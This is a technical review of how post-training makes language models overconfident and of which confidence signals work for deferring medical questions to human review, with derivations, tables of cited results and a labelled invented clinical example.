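*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and aligned versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The average expected calibration error (ECE), calculated from the probabilities of all four options, was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the aligned ones. The aligned models' ECE rose to 0.22 when the questions were in the chat format that users normally see. Accuracy improved by 3.7 percentage points with post-training and by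 another 1.1 with the chat format.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations of good answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, so the model's probabilities tend to match the frequencies in the demonstrations. If the demonstrations directly answer questions the model knows nothing about, it can learn to answer such questions confidently. Fine-tuning on correct answers can instead produce confidence that matches accuracy. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared three methods of training Qwen3-4B on identical data. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation made calibration worse.

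### How preference training changes the odds

In preference training, people or another model compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that get high scores from the reward model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains that training also keeps the model close to its starting point, called the reference model, to stop its language from drifting.

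For one question, let $r(y)$ be the reward of answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ its probability under the reference model and $\pi(y)$ its probability under the trained model. Training maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures the distance from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for it. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the maximum requires a constant $\lambda$ such that, for every answer,

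$$r(y) - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta - \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results. Whether an answer is true matters only if the reward depends on it.

Suppose the reference model assigns probability 0.6 to one answer and 0.4 to another, the first has a reward advantage of 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds of the first answer rise from 1.5 to $1.5 \times e^{2} \approx 11.1$, a probability of 0.92, whether or not that answer is true. If the second answer had the advantage instead, its probability would rise from 0.4 to 0.83.

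In the standard model of human preferences, 73% of raters prefer an answer whose reward is 1 higher than the alternative's. The trained model favours that answer more strongly than either the raters or the reference model did. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this preference collapse. They argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option.

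With two candidate answers and a reward advantage of $\Delta r$, the effect on the first answer's log-odds is a simple addition:

$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{1-\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

If $\Delta r$ were the same for every question's leading answer, training would keep the cases in the same order of confidence, and a new threshold could accept the same cases as before. The order changes when $\Delta r$ varies for reasons unrelated to truth, such as an assertive tone. An answer at 0.90 with no reward advantage stays at 0.90, while the answer that started at 0.60 overtakes it at 0.92. Temperature scaling can't restore the order, because it divides all log-odds by the same number. The temperature that returns the second answer to 0.60 lowers the first to 0.59.

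Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often prefer high-confidence responses whether or not they are correct. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) trained two already aligned models further with a leading reward model. On school mathematics problems, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 12.2% to 17.8% for Gemma 2 2B and from 42.9% to 51.2% for a version of Qwen 2.5 7B. Accuracy fell by 3 and 7 percentage points respectively, which accounts for part of the increase in ECE.

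### Margin growth in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the reward model. Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives $r(y) = \beta\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta\ln Z$, so the reward advantage of a preferred answer $y_w$ over a rejected answer $y_l$ is $\beta\Delta$, with

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

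The loss for the pair is $-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Its slope with respect to the margin $\Delta$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which is negative at every finite margin, so widening the margin always lowers the loss, but by less as the margin grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, the slope is −0.05 at a margin of 0, −0.027 at 10 and −0.0007 at 50.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Paradox* that this pressure is especially harmful for facts the model doesn't know. For these facts, the reference model gives both answers similar probabilities, so training can lower the loss by making the model more certain without teaching it anything about the fact.

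$\Delta$ can grow without limit only if a pair always carries the same label. If the data contained every rater's vote, and 73% chose one answer and 27% the other, the opposing votes would balance at $\beta\Delta \approx 1$. Preference datasets commonly contain each pair only once, so there are no opposing votes to limit the growth.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, DPO made calibration worse even though the preference data was accurate. The preferred answer was always the correct label, and the rejected answer was a randomly chosen wrong label or, for open questions, an empty reply.

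### Rewards for right answers

Reasoning models usually go through another training stage, in which a program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Damani and colleagues point out that a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and abstaining gets the same reward as answering wrongly.

Suppose a model cannot distinguish between the questions in a group where answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. If it answers A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, as a calibrated model would, its average reward is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. If it always answers A, its average reward is 0.60. Training therefore moves the probability of A towards 1, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

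Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) give a more general proof in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. Average reward is a weighted sum of the probabilities of the possible reasoning paths, so a model can maximize it by putting all its probability on one correct path. They state that every optimum has this form, but this is too strong, because if several paths are correct, any mixture of them earns the same reward.

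In their experiment, Qwen3-8B's mean confidence on competition mathematics rose during training from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because the rise in accuracy closed part of the gap between confidence and accuracy. But a version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362, and AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749. A developer who tracked only ECE would have seen an improvement, even though the model's confidence had become worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

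Public benchmarks create a similar incentive. Kalai and colleagues compare a model that admits uncertainty with an otherwise identical one that always guesses. If right answers earn one point and everything else earns none, the guesser scores higher. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

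### Overconfidence in the model's own answers

The chat format can also inflate stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the six aligned models questions, each with one of its four options as the proposed answer. They placed the answer either in the model's own previous turn or in the user's message, then asked how likely it was to be correct. Depending on how the researchers asked, the models' average confidence in the same answer was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when it appeared in their own turn.

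Only one option can be right, so a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The totals ranged from 135% to 243% when the answer came from the user and from 198% to 315% when it appeared to be the model's own. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have made confidence higher for the user's answers. GPT-5.2 was also more confident in its own answers, by 8 to 22 points.

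Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend putting the model's answer in the user's message before asking for a confidence figure. This improves calibration without retraining, but they did not measure AUROC, so its value for deferral is unknown. If the bias added the same amount to every answer's confidence, removing it would not change how the answers rank by confidence. Their plots suggest that the amount varies, since some wrong answers got almost no confidence in the user's message but up to 60% in the model's own turn.

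### Five model pairs on 22,267 questions

Huang and colleagues published the largest before-and-after comparison in September 2026. They tested the base and aligned versions of five open models on 22,267 short factual questions, many about obscure people and works. For each answer, they recorded the geometric mean of its word probabilities and used 0.95 as the threshold for high confidence.

The table gives each figure before and after alignment. Coverage and selective risk follow from the study's counts.

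| Model | High-confidence errors | ECE | Coverage at 0.95 | Selective risk at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 0.097 → 0.378 | 11% → 25% | 3.9% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 0.042 → 0.400 | 9% → 31% | 2.6% → 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 0.018 → 0.262 | 6% → 25% | 2.6% → 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 0.017 → 0.264 | 8% → 24% | 3.2% → 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 0.066 → 0.371 | 13% → 40% | 3.7% → 23.5% |

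High-confidence errors increased 10- to 35-fold, partly because coverage grew two- to fourfold. The error rate among accepted answers also rose three- to tenfold. Two annotators checked 500 of the high-confidence errors by hand and confirmed 493 as genuine.

Raising the confidence threshold helps only partly. When the researchers discarded the least confident 30% of the aligned models' high-confidence answers, the error rate fell from 25.4% to 20.9% for Mistral-7B and from 26.2% to 18.0% for Qwen3-8B.

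Sampling repeated answers did not expose most of these errors either. With some randomness in the sampling, Mistral-7B gave the same wrong answer 68% of the time. Huang and colleagues report that the AUROC of semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for aligned ones, but they don't break these figures down by model. Their detailed results for agreement between samples, 0.535 and 0.516, cover only high-confidence answers, which are harder to rank. If the 0.51 comes from the same subset, the drop across all answers may be smaller.

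The researchers compared the published training stages of one LLaMA-3.1-8B model, Tülu 3, to find out which stage causes the problem. Its answers were about equally long at every stage.

| Stage | Coverage at 0.95 | High-confidence errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7% | 63 | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | 24% | 621 | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning with checked answers | 28% | 852 | 13% |

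Every stage made the model more confident and raised the error rate among accepted answers. DPO added the most high-confidence errors. In a second model family, supervised fine-tuning seemed to reduce these errors from 186 to 13, but the fine-tuned version answered in full sentences. Ordinary words such as "the" and "official" have many alternatives, which lowers a sentence's average probability. At a threshold of 0.80, the fine-tuned version made slightly more errors than the base model.

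To separate the effect of training from that of the chat format, the researchers also gave the aligned models a question-and-answer prompt without chat formatting and counted high-confidence errors again.

| Model | Base | Aligned, chat format | Aligned, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

With the plain prompt, 51% of the increase remained for Mistral-7B, 34% for Qwen3-8B and 15% for LLaMA-3-8B. These figures do not support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the changed weights account for most of the increase. The prompts were not fully matched either, since the base models also saw two worked examples. Even so, the aligned models made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many high-confidence errors as the base models (the paper's introduction gives 6.0 as the upper end). On MMLU, by contrast, Sanz-Guerrero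 and colleagues found that training raised ECE far more than the chat format did. The format may matter more when the model has to write its own answer.

The study has other inconsistencies. After alignment, accuracy falls by 8 to 11 percentage points in the main results but rises in the breakdown by dataset. The aligned Qwen3-8B makes 1,768 high-confidence errors in one table and 924 in another. Both tables still support the central finding, because high-confidence errors increase at least tenfold for every model listed. Lower accuracy cannot explain an increase this large, since total errors in the main results rose by only 14% to 24%. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in frontier models remains unknown.

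### Where the damage is smaller

Calibration varies among aligned models. Xiao and colleagues left Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B out of their repair experiments because its calibration was already decent, and used the Tülu version instead. In the MMLU comparison, the aligned Llama 3.1 models had ECEs of 0.17 (8B) and 0.11 (70B), while Gemma 3 4B reached 0.42. Training recipes and model size therefore seem to affect calibration considerably. Huang and colleagues found that further DPO training did not cause runaway margin growth in Qwen3-8B.

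Some information about correctness also remains in the model's internal activations after DPO. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Mistral-7B's activations to separate confident right answers from confident errors. Near the final layer, its AUROC was 0.809 before DPO and 0.804 after ten passes through the preference data. This suggests that the training distorted the model's output more than its underlying knowledge, though using the classifier requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals.

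Damani and colleagues found something similar after right-or-wrong reward training. The model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), but the probabilities of its answer words reached 0.72. These probabilities were almost as poorly calibrated as stated confidence (ECE 0.36 and 0.37), but they could still have been useful with a threshold tuned on labelled cases. On other datasets, the AUROC of the probabilities fell to 0.60.

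### Repairs during training

Xiao and colleagues improved the calibration of four aligned models by fine-tuning them on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers, some of them from medical exams. On new questions from the same sources, expected calibration error fell from 14–20% to 2–7%. Temperature scaling reduced it only to 6–11%. Accuracy rose slightly after fine-tuning, and the models did about as well as before in comparisons of chat quality.

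Fine-tuning's advantage over temperature scaling was less consistent on a science exam outside the training data. Fine-tuning gave clearly lower ECE for two models, temperature scaling did better for a third, and the two methods nearly tied for the fourth. A more intensive version of fine-tuning raised accuracy on familiar material much further, from 62% to 83% for the Tülu model, but left ECE at 9% instead of 2%. Xiao and colleagues did not report AUROC, so the benefit for deferral is uncertain.

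Bounded margins address the problem within DPO itself. Huang and colleagues replace $\beta\Delta$ in the loss with the smaller of $\beta\Delta$ and a ceiling:

$$M_{\max} = 3.8\, e^{-H/\ln|V|}.$$

Here $H$ measures the reference model's uncertainty about the first word, and $|V|$ is the size of its vocabulary. The ceiling is 3.8 when the reference model is certain and about 1.4 when it assigns every word the same probability. Once the margin reaches the ceiling, training on that pair no longer widens it.

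After one pass through the data, Mistral-7B made 1,630 high-confidence errors with standard DPO and 1,591 with the bound, a 2.4% reduction. After eight passes, it made 2,409 with standard DPO and 1,559 with the bound, a 35.3% reduction. The gap grew mostly because standard DPO got worse with longer training. The model made 1,615 such errors before training with either method, so the bound mainly prevented an increase. ECE still rose under the bounded method, from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten.

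RLCR, the method of Damani and colleagues, changes the reward. The model states a confidence $q$ with its answer and receives

$$R = z - (q - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2.$$

The average reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. A logarithmic penalty would not guarantee this. Under that penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right would get $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would get 0.

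Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward on questions that require combining facts from several passages, and tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets:

| Test | Training reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar questions | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Similar questions | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Other datasets | Right or wrong | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
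| Other datasets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR improved both calibration and ranking, and the better ranking carried over to the other datasets. At an AUROC of 0.68, a wrong answer still gets more confidence than a right one in roughly a third of comparisons. In a separate experiment on mathematics, ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with ordinary reward training.

Ma and colleagues found that RLCR can lower accuracy. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B scored 32.8% after RLCR and 40.0% after ordinary reward training. They argue that when a model is overconfident, the changes that improve calibration conflict with those that improve accuracy. Their method rewards the reasoning and the confidence figure separately. The target for the confidence figure combines whether the answer is correct with the share of correct answers among several attempts at the same question.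 Across five benchmarks, the method averaged 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. On the 2024 competition problems, its AUROC was 0.914, compared with 0.823 for RLCR.

Developers can also train a model to abstain by rewarding it for answering "I don't know." *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate such rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

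Van Niekerk and colleagues tried to improve calibration without labels by ranking a model's sampled answers by its own confidence and training it to prefer the more confident ones. On an elementary science test, Gemma 2 2B's ECE fell from 16.1% to 5.1% with reinforcement learning but rose to 18.8% with DPO. On school mathematics, ECE hardly changed with reinforcement learning and rose to 17.4% with DPO. The method is risky for deferral because it can also reinforce confident errors.

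Changing the prompt takes less work than retraining. Huang and colleagues tested five ways to reduce high-confidence errors without changing the model, and required each to keep at least 97% of the confident right answers. Under that condition, the methods removed at most about 8% of the errors. A deferral system doesn't need such a strict requirement, because withholding a right answer only adds a human review. One rejected prompt instructed the model to reply "I do not know" unless it was completely confident. With Qwen3-8B, it removed 75% of the high-confidence errors and 35% of the confident right answers, which would make sense where avoiding errors matters much more than avoiding extra reviews. With the other three models, it removed only 5% to 18% of the errors.

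### Frontier models

Developers of frontier models rarely publish the figures needed to assess this effect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed models including Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 and found no calibration figures for nine model families. They note that the earlier GPT-4 report included such figures but later releases did not. Their review dates from around May 2026, so it does not cover models released since.

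Outside researchers can measure the calibration of a finished commercial model, as Yao and colleagues did for gpt-6-luna. They would also need the base version to isolate the effect of post-training, but the leading American developers do not release base versions of their frontier models.

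## Ways of measuring a language model's confidence, tested on medical questions

A hospital that buys a finished model can choose which confidence signal to compare with the deferral threshold, though it cannot undo the model's post-training. Some signals can be computed from the model's text alone, while others require its word probabilities, its internal activations or a set of labelled cases. Different signals can give different confidence levels for the same answer, and none performs best on every test of medical questions.

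### How to compute each signal

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each one. If an answer has $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, then

$$P(\text{answer}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad \text{average token confidence} = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Bigr)^{1/T}.$$

If every token has a probability of 0.95, average token confidence is 0.95 at any length, but the probability of the whole answer is 0.21 at 30 tokens and 0.05 at 60. Both measures depend on wording as well as content, because a model may have several ways to phrase a diagnosis even when it gives only one. On multiple-choice questions, researchers can avoid this by reading only the probability of the option letter. Token probabilities require no computation beyond the original run, but the provider has to reveal them. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra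 and colleagues (2026) left OpenAI's reasoning models out of one experiment because OpenAI does not reveal these probabilities.

Asking a model to state its confidence requires only its text output, so the method works with any model. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) had each model answer a question, then showed it the question and answer again and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) had each model divide 100 points among the four answer options. In both cases, the model generates the numbers as text, and post-training tends to inflate them.

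A related signal is the model's probability that its own answer is true, often written P(True). The operator shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the token probabilities of the two replies:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{"True"})}{p(\text{"True"}) + p(\text{"False"})}.$$

This method takes one short extra run of the model and access to token probabilities. It measures confidence in the answer's content, so the number of ways to phrase the answer matters less. Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that models can sometimes predict whether their own answers are right if the question has a suitable format. Machcha and colleagues cite that result but do not consider it a complete solution for high-stakes use.

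Agreement between repeated samples is the share of runs that give the most common answer. An entropy score also takes account of how the other runs are spread. If a share $p_i$ of the runs gives answer $i$, and there are $k$ options, then

$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad \text{entropy score} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 k}.$$

Five runs that give A, A, A, B, B and five that give A, A, A, B, C both have 60% agreement, but with five options their entropy scores are 0.58 and 0.41, respectively. For free text, semantic entropy first groups answers with the same meaning, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as one answer, then calculates $H$ over the groups. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) used ten runs per question and grouped them by the option chosen. These signals can be calculated from the model's text alone, but ten runs take about ten times as much computation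 as one.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations $h$ and estimates the probability that an answer is correct, for example as $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$. It learns $w$ and $b$ from answers already marked right or wrong. A probe needs only one run of the model per case, but it requires access to the activations, which commercial interfaces do not normally provide. The classifier that Huang and colleagues trained on Mistral-7B's activations was a probe. The patterns that a probe learns to associate with correct answers in its training questions may not hold for other kinds of questions.

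A decision head replaces the written answer altogether. *OmniMed-Jev* adds one to MedGemma-1.5-4B, an open medical model that reads images and text. The input lists the possible answers and puts a marker after each. A small network with about 1.06 million parameters reads the activations at each marker, together with a representation of the case, and gives option $k$ a score $z_k$. The probabilities are

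$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_l e^{z_l}}.$$

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct option. This is the same kind of loss that gives base models fairly well-calibrated word probabilities. Running the trained model once yields both the answer and its confidence. The method requires a list of possible answers, labelled cases and permission to retrain the model.

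An invented case shows how far the signals can diverge. A patient has a mechanical mitral valve and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots. The model must choose between apixaban, warfarin, dabigatran and aspirin, and the correct answer is warfarin. The model chooses apixaban, which is a standard drug for atrial fibrillation but is unsuitable for patients with mechanical valves. In 20 runs, it chooses apixaban 18 times and warfarin twice.

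| Signal | Access needed | Cost per case | Invented value | At a threshold of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | Token probabilities | One run | 0.98 | Accept |
| Stated confidence | Text | One or two runs | 0.95 | Accept |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One run and a short check | 0.60 | Defer |
| Agreement | Text | 20 runs | 0.90 | Accept |
| Entropy score | Text | The same 20 runs | 0.77 | Defer |
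| Probe | Activations, labelled answers | One run | 0.35 | Defer |
| Decision head | Weights, labelled cases | One run, no written answer | 0.55 | Defer |

The letter has a probability of 0.98 because it follows a written explanation that already recommends apixaban. Agreement and the entropy score come from the same 20 answers but fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A single case can't show which signal is best, since a signal that gave every answer 0.35 would also defer this error.

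### Errors that repeat

Repeated sampling measures how consistently a model gives an answer, so it misses errors that the model makes every time. If the model gives a particular wrong answer with probability $s$ on each run, the chance that all $n$ runs give it is $s^n$. At $s = 0.99$, all 20 of 20 runs give the wrong answer 82% of the time. Adding runs does not help, because the share of runs that give an answer only gets closer to the model's probability of giving it, whether the answer is right or wrong.

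Sampling a model repeatedly exposes guesses, because a model that chose evenly among four options would rarely give the same answer in 10 of 20 runs. Agreement between runs also ranked realistic cases well in Zhang and colleagues' diagnostic simulation.

In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o's repeated answers were highly consistent, with a kappa of 0.77 to 0.79 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But its majority answer was right in only 47% of cases, and the level of agreement did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones significantly better than chance. Majority voting did not improve Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy, which was 70 of 94 cases in a single run and 68 with voting over 20 runs. That difference could be due to chance, but Han and colleagues suggest that consistent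 errors limited what voting could correct.

### Three reasons to defer

A low confidence score does not show why a case needs review. In the valve example, the model lacks knowledge. The record is complete and the question has a clear answer, so a cardiologist or a better model could answer it.

Other cases are ambiguous. If the patient had no mechanical valve but had a high risk of stroke and repeated bleeding from the gut, well-informed doctors could disagree about whether to prescribe an anticoagulant at all. The reviewer then adds a judgement about the risks and the patient's wishes.

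Information can also be missing. The right drug after a mitral valve replacement may depend on whether the new valve is mechanical or made of animal tissue. If the record says only "mitral valve replacement", a reviewer who sees nothing else can't tell which drug is right, so someone has to find the operation report or ask the patient.

Agreement between runs can fall for any of these reasons. It can also stay high when information is missing, if the model assumes the same type of valve every time. A deferral system that sends only a score therefore leaves the reviewer to work out what the case needs.

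### Stated confidence on exam questions

Omar and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, on 1,965 questions, made up of 655 licensing-exam questions from five specialties and two rephrased versions of each. The models' average confidence was 76.1% on right answers and 74.4% on wrong ones. GPT-4o had one of the widest gaps, 64.4% when right and 59.0% when wrong. If its scores follow bell curves with the spreads given in the paper, its AUROC is only about 0.60. Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong. Newer models have since replaced all twelve.

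GPT-4o was underconfident in this test, with an average confidence of 63% and an accuracy of 74%. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) asked it for a single confidence figure on each of 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. There it was overconfident, with an average confidence of 91% and an accuracy of 78%. The questions differed, so the format may not explain the whole reversal, but a threshold set with one prompt can't be assumed to work with another.

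GPT-5 did much better on the same 500 questions. Its stated confidence averaged 81%, its accuracy was 83% and its ECE was 0.040. Only 3.4% of its answers were both wrong and given with at least 80% confidence, compared with 18.0% for GPT-4o.

Boie and colleagues also got fairly good results from newer models. They drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in the same exam collection and calculated ECE for each specialty. The table shows the averages.

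| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

The true calibration error of the two best models may be even lower than these figures, because small samples inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model were right 90% of the time and its 100 answers fell evenly into four bins, chance alone would produce an average ECE of about 0.05.

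Boie and colleagues interpret an ECE of 0.10 as at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten. This does not follow, since a model that states 60% confidence and is right 70% of the time has the same ECE. They did not report AUROC, so the study does not show how well the scores would select cases for review.

### Differences between specialties

Expected calibration error (ECE) varied about threefold between specialties in Boie and colleagues' study. Averaged over the six models, it was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for questions about social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. The researchers did not control for difficulty or question style, so the difference may come from the questions rather than the specialties.

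Testoni and Calixto compared several confidence signals on 1,810 questions from eleven specialties, using ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy performed best overall. Token probabilities were generally poor at calibration and ranking, while stated confidence tended to improve with model size. Testoni and Calixto note that Savage and colleagues had similarly found in 2025 that agreement between samples outperformed other signals on diagnosis and treatment questions.

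The most accurate model often did not have the best confidence signal. On paediatric questions, DeepSeek-R1-70B was right 89% of the time but less well calibrated than Llama-3.1-70B, which was right 85% of the time. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the highest overall AUROC with semantic entropy, although its calibration was among the worst. This may be because a weak model often guesses and its guesses vary between runs, whereas a stronger model's errors are more often consistent.

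However, ranking answers well by confidence can't make up for low accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B got only 51% of the questions on obstetrics and gynaecology right, so even with a perfect ranking, a system could accept no more than 51% of its answers without error.

The results also depended on the kind of question. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, which its developers had trained further on medical text, was the most accurate model on questions about procedures, at 71.5%, but had the worst calibration and ranking on them. A threshold that keeps errors within tolerance on one department's questions may therefore fail on another's. The ten models are now old, so a hospital would need to repeat the comparison with its own model.

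### Ultrasound cases

Han and colleagues tested four models on 94 multiple-choice cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each model received the images and a short patient description, and answered every case 20 times with a stated confidence. The society's subscribers, mainly radiologists and trainees, had a median accuracy of 59% on these cases.

The researchers also tried a combined score, which multiplies an answer's share of the runs by its average stated confidence. If 12 of 20 runs choose an answer with an average confidence of 80%, its score is $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$. The table gives the AUROC of three signals.

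| Model | Accuracy, majority of 20 runs | Stated confidence, one run | Agreement, 20 runs | Combined score, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 72% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Repeated sampling turned a nearly useless signal into a good one for Gemini-3-Pro, but for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, stated confidence from a single run did about as well as 20 runs. With only 94 cases, most differences within a row are smaller than the statistical uncertainty. Han and colleagues devised the combined score on these same cases, so its results need to be confirmed on new ones.

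The combined score reduced GPT-5's ECE from 0.176 for single-run stated confidence to 0.098. Part of this improvement comes from multiplying two fractions, which gives a number no larger than either and so helps any overconfident model. GPT-5's stated confidence was much less well calibrated on these image questions than on the written exam questions, where its ECE was 0.040 and 0.063, so a threshold tested on text questions should not be used for images.

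Repeated sampling was slow and used many tokens. GPT-5 needed 71 seconds and about 6,300 tokens for one answer, and 29 minutes and about 128,000 tokens for 20. Ten runs were roughly enough for stable results. Sending the requests at the same time would shorten the wait but not reduce the number of tokens.

To find a substitute that needs less computation, Testoni and Calixto analyzed the text that reasoning models generate before answering. They counted its tokens, the questions it contained and the occurrences of "Wait". They then fitted a regression on 40% of the medical questions to predict from these counts whether an answer was correct, and tested it on the rest.

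| Signal | Runs | AUROC, DeepSeek-R1-70B | AUROC, s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 1 | 0.661 | 0.735 |
| Whole-answer probability | 1 | 0.686 | 0.773 |
| Counts from the reasoning text | 1 | 0.793 | 0.769 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.837 | 0.861 |

The counts clearly improved on token probabilities for DeepSeek-R1-70B but not for s1.1-32B. Semantic entropy ranked answers best for both models. The regression had a lower expected calibration error than semantic entropy, but it was trained on labelled answers, while semantic entropy was not recalibrated.

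### Answers to patients about radiology reports

Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, used GPT-4o to write 2,000 questions like those patients ask about what a report means for them, based on 200 real radiology reports. GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered each question twice, once with details such as the patient's age and insurance and once without, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the 12,000 answers.

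Four radiologists decided the final grades for a sample of 1,200 answers, and 90.5% of the automated grades matched theirs. The radiologists had read the grading model's explanations before settling disputed grades, which may have raised the agreement rate.

Of the answers with clinically significant errors, 88.4% had a confidence of 8 or more. This figure is hard to interpret without the share of all answers that scored as high, which was over 99% for GPT-4o mini. About 16% of that model's high-confidence answers were inadequate, the same as among all its answers, so sending those that scored below 8 to humans would barely have lowered the share of inadequate answers.

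Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores were more useful for catching the worst errors. Of its 26 clinically significant errors, 10 had a confidence below 8. The study's error rates imply that only 3% to 4% of the model's answers scored that low, so a reviewer could have caught more than a third of these errors by checking about one answer in 30. The counts are small, and the threshold would have caught few of the less serious errors. Newer models have replaced at least the two older models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

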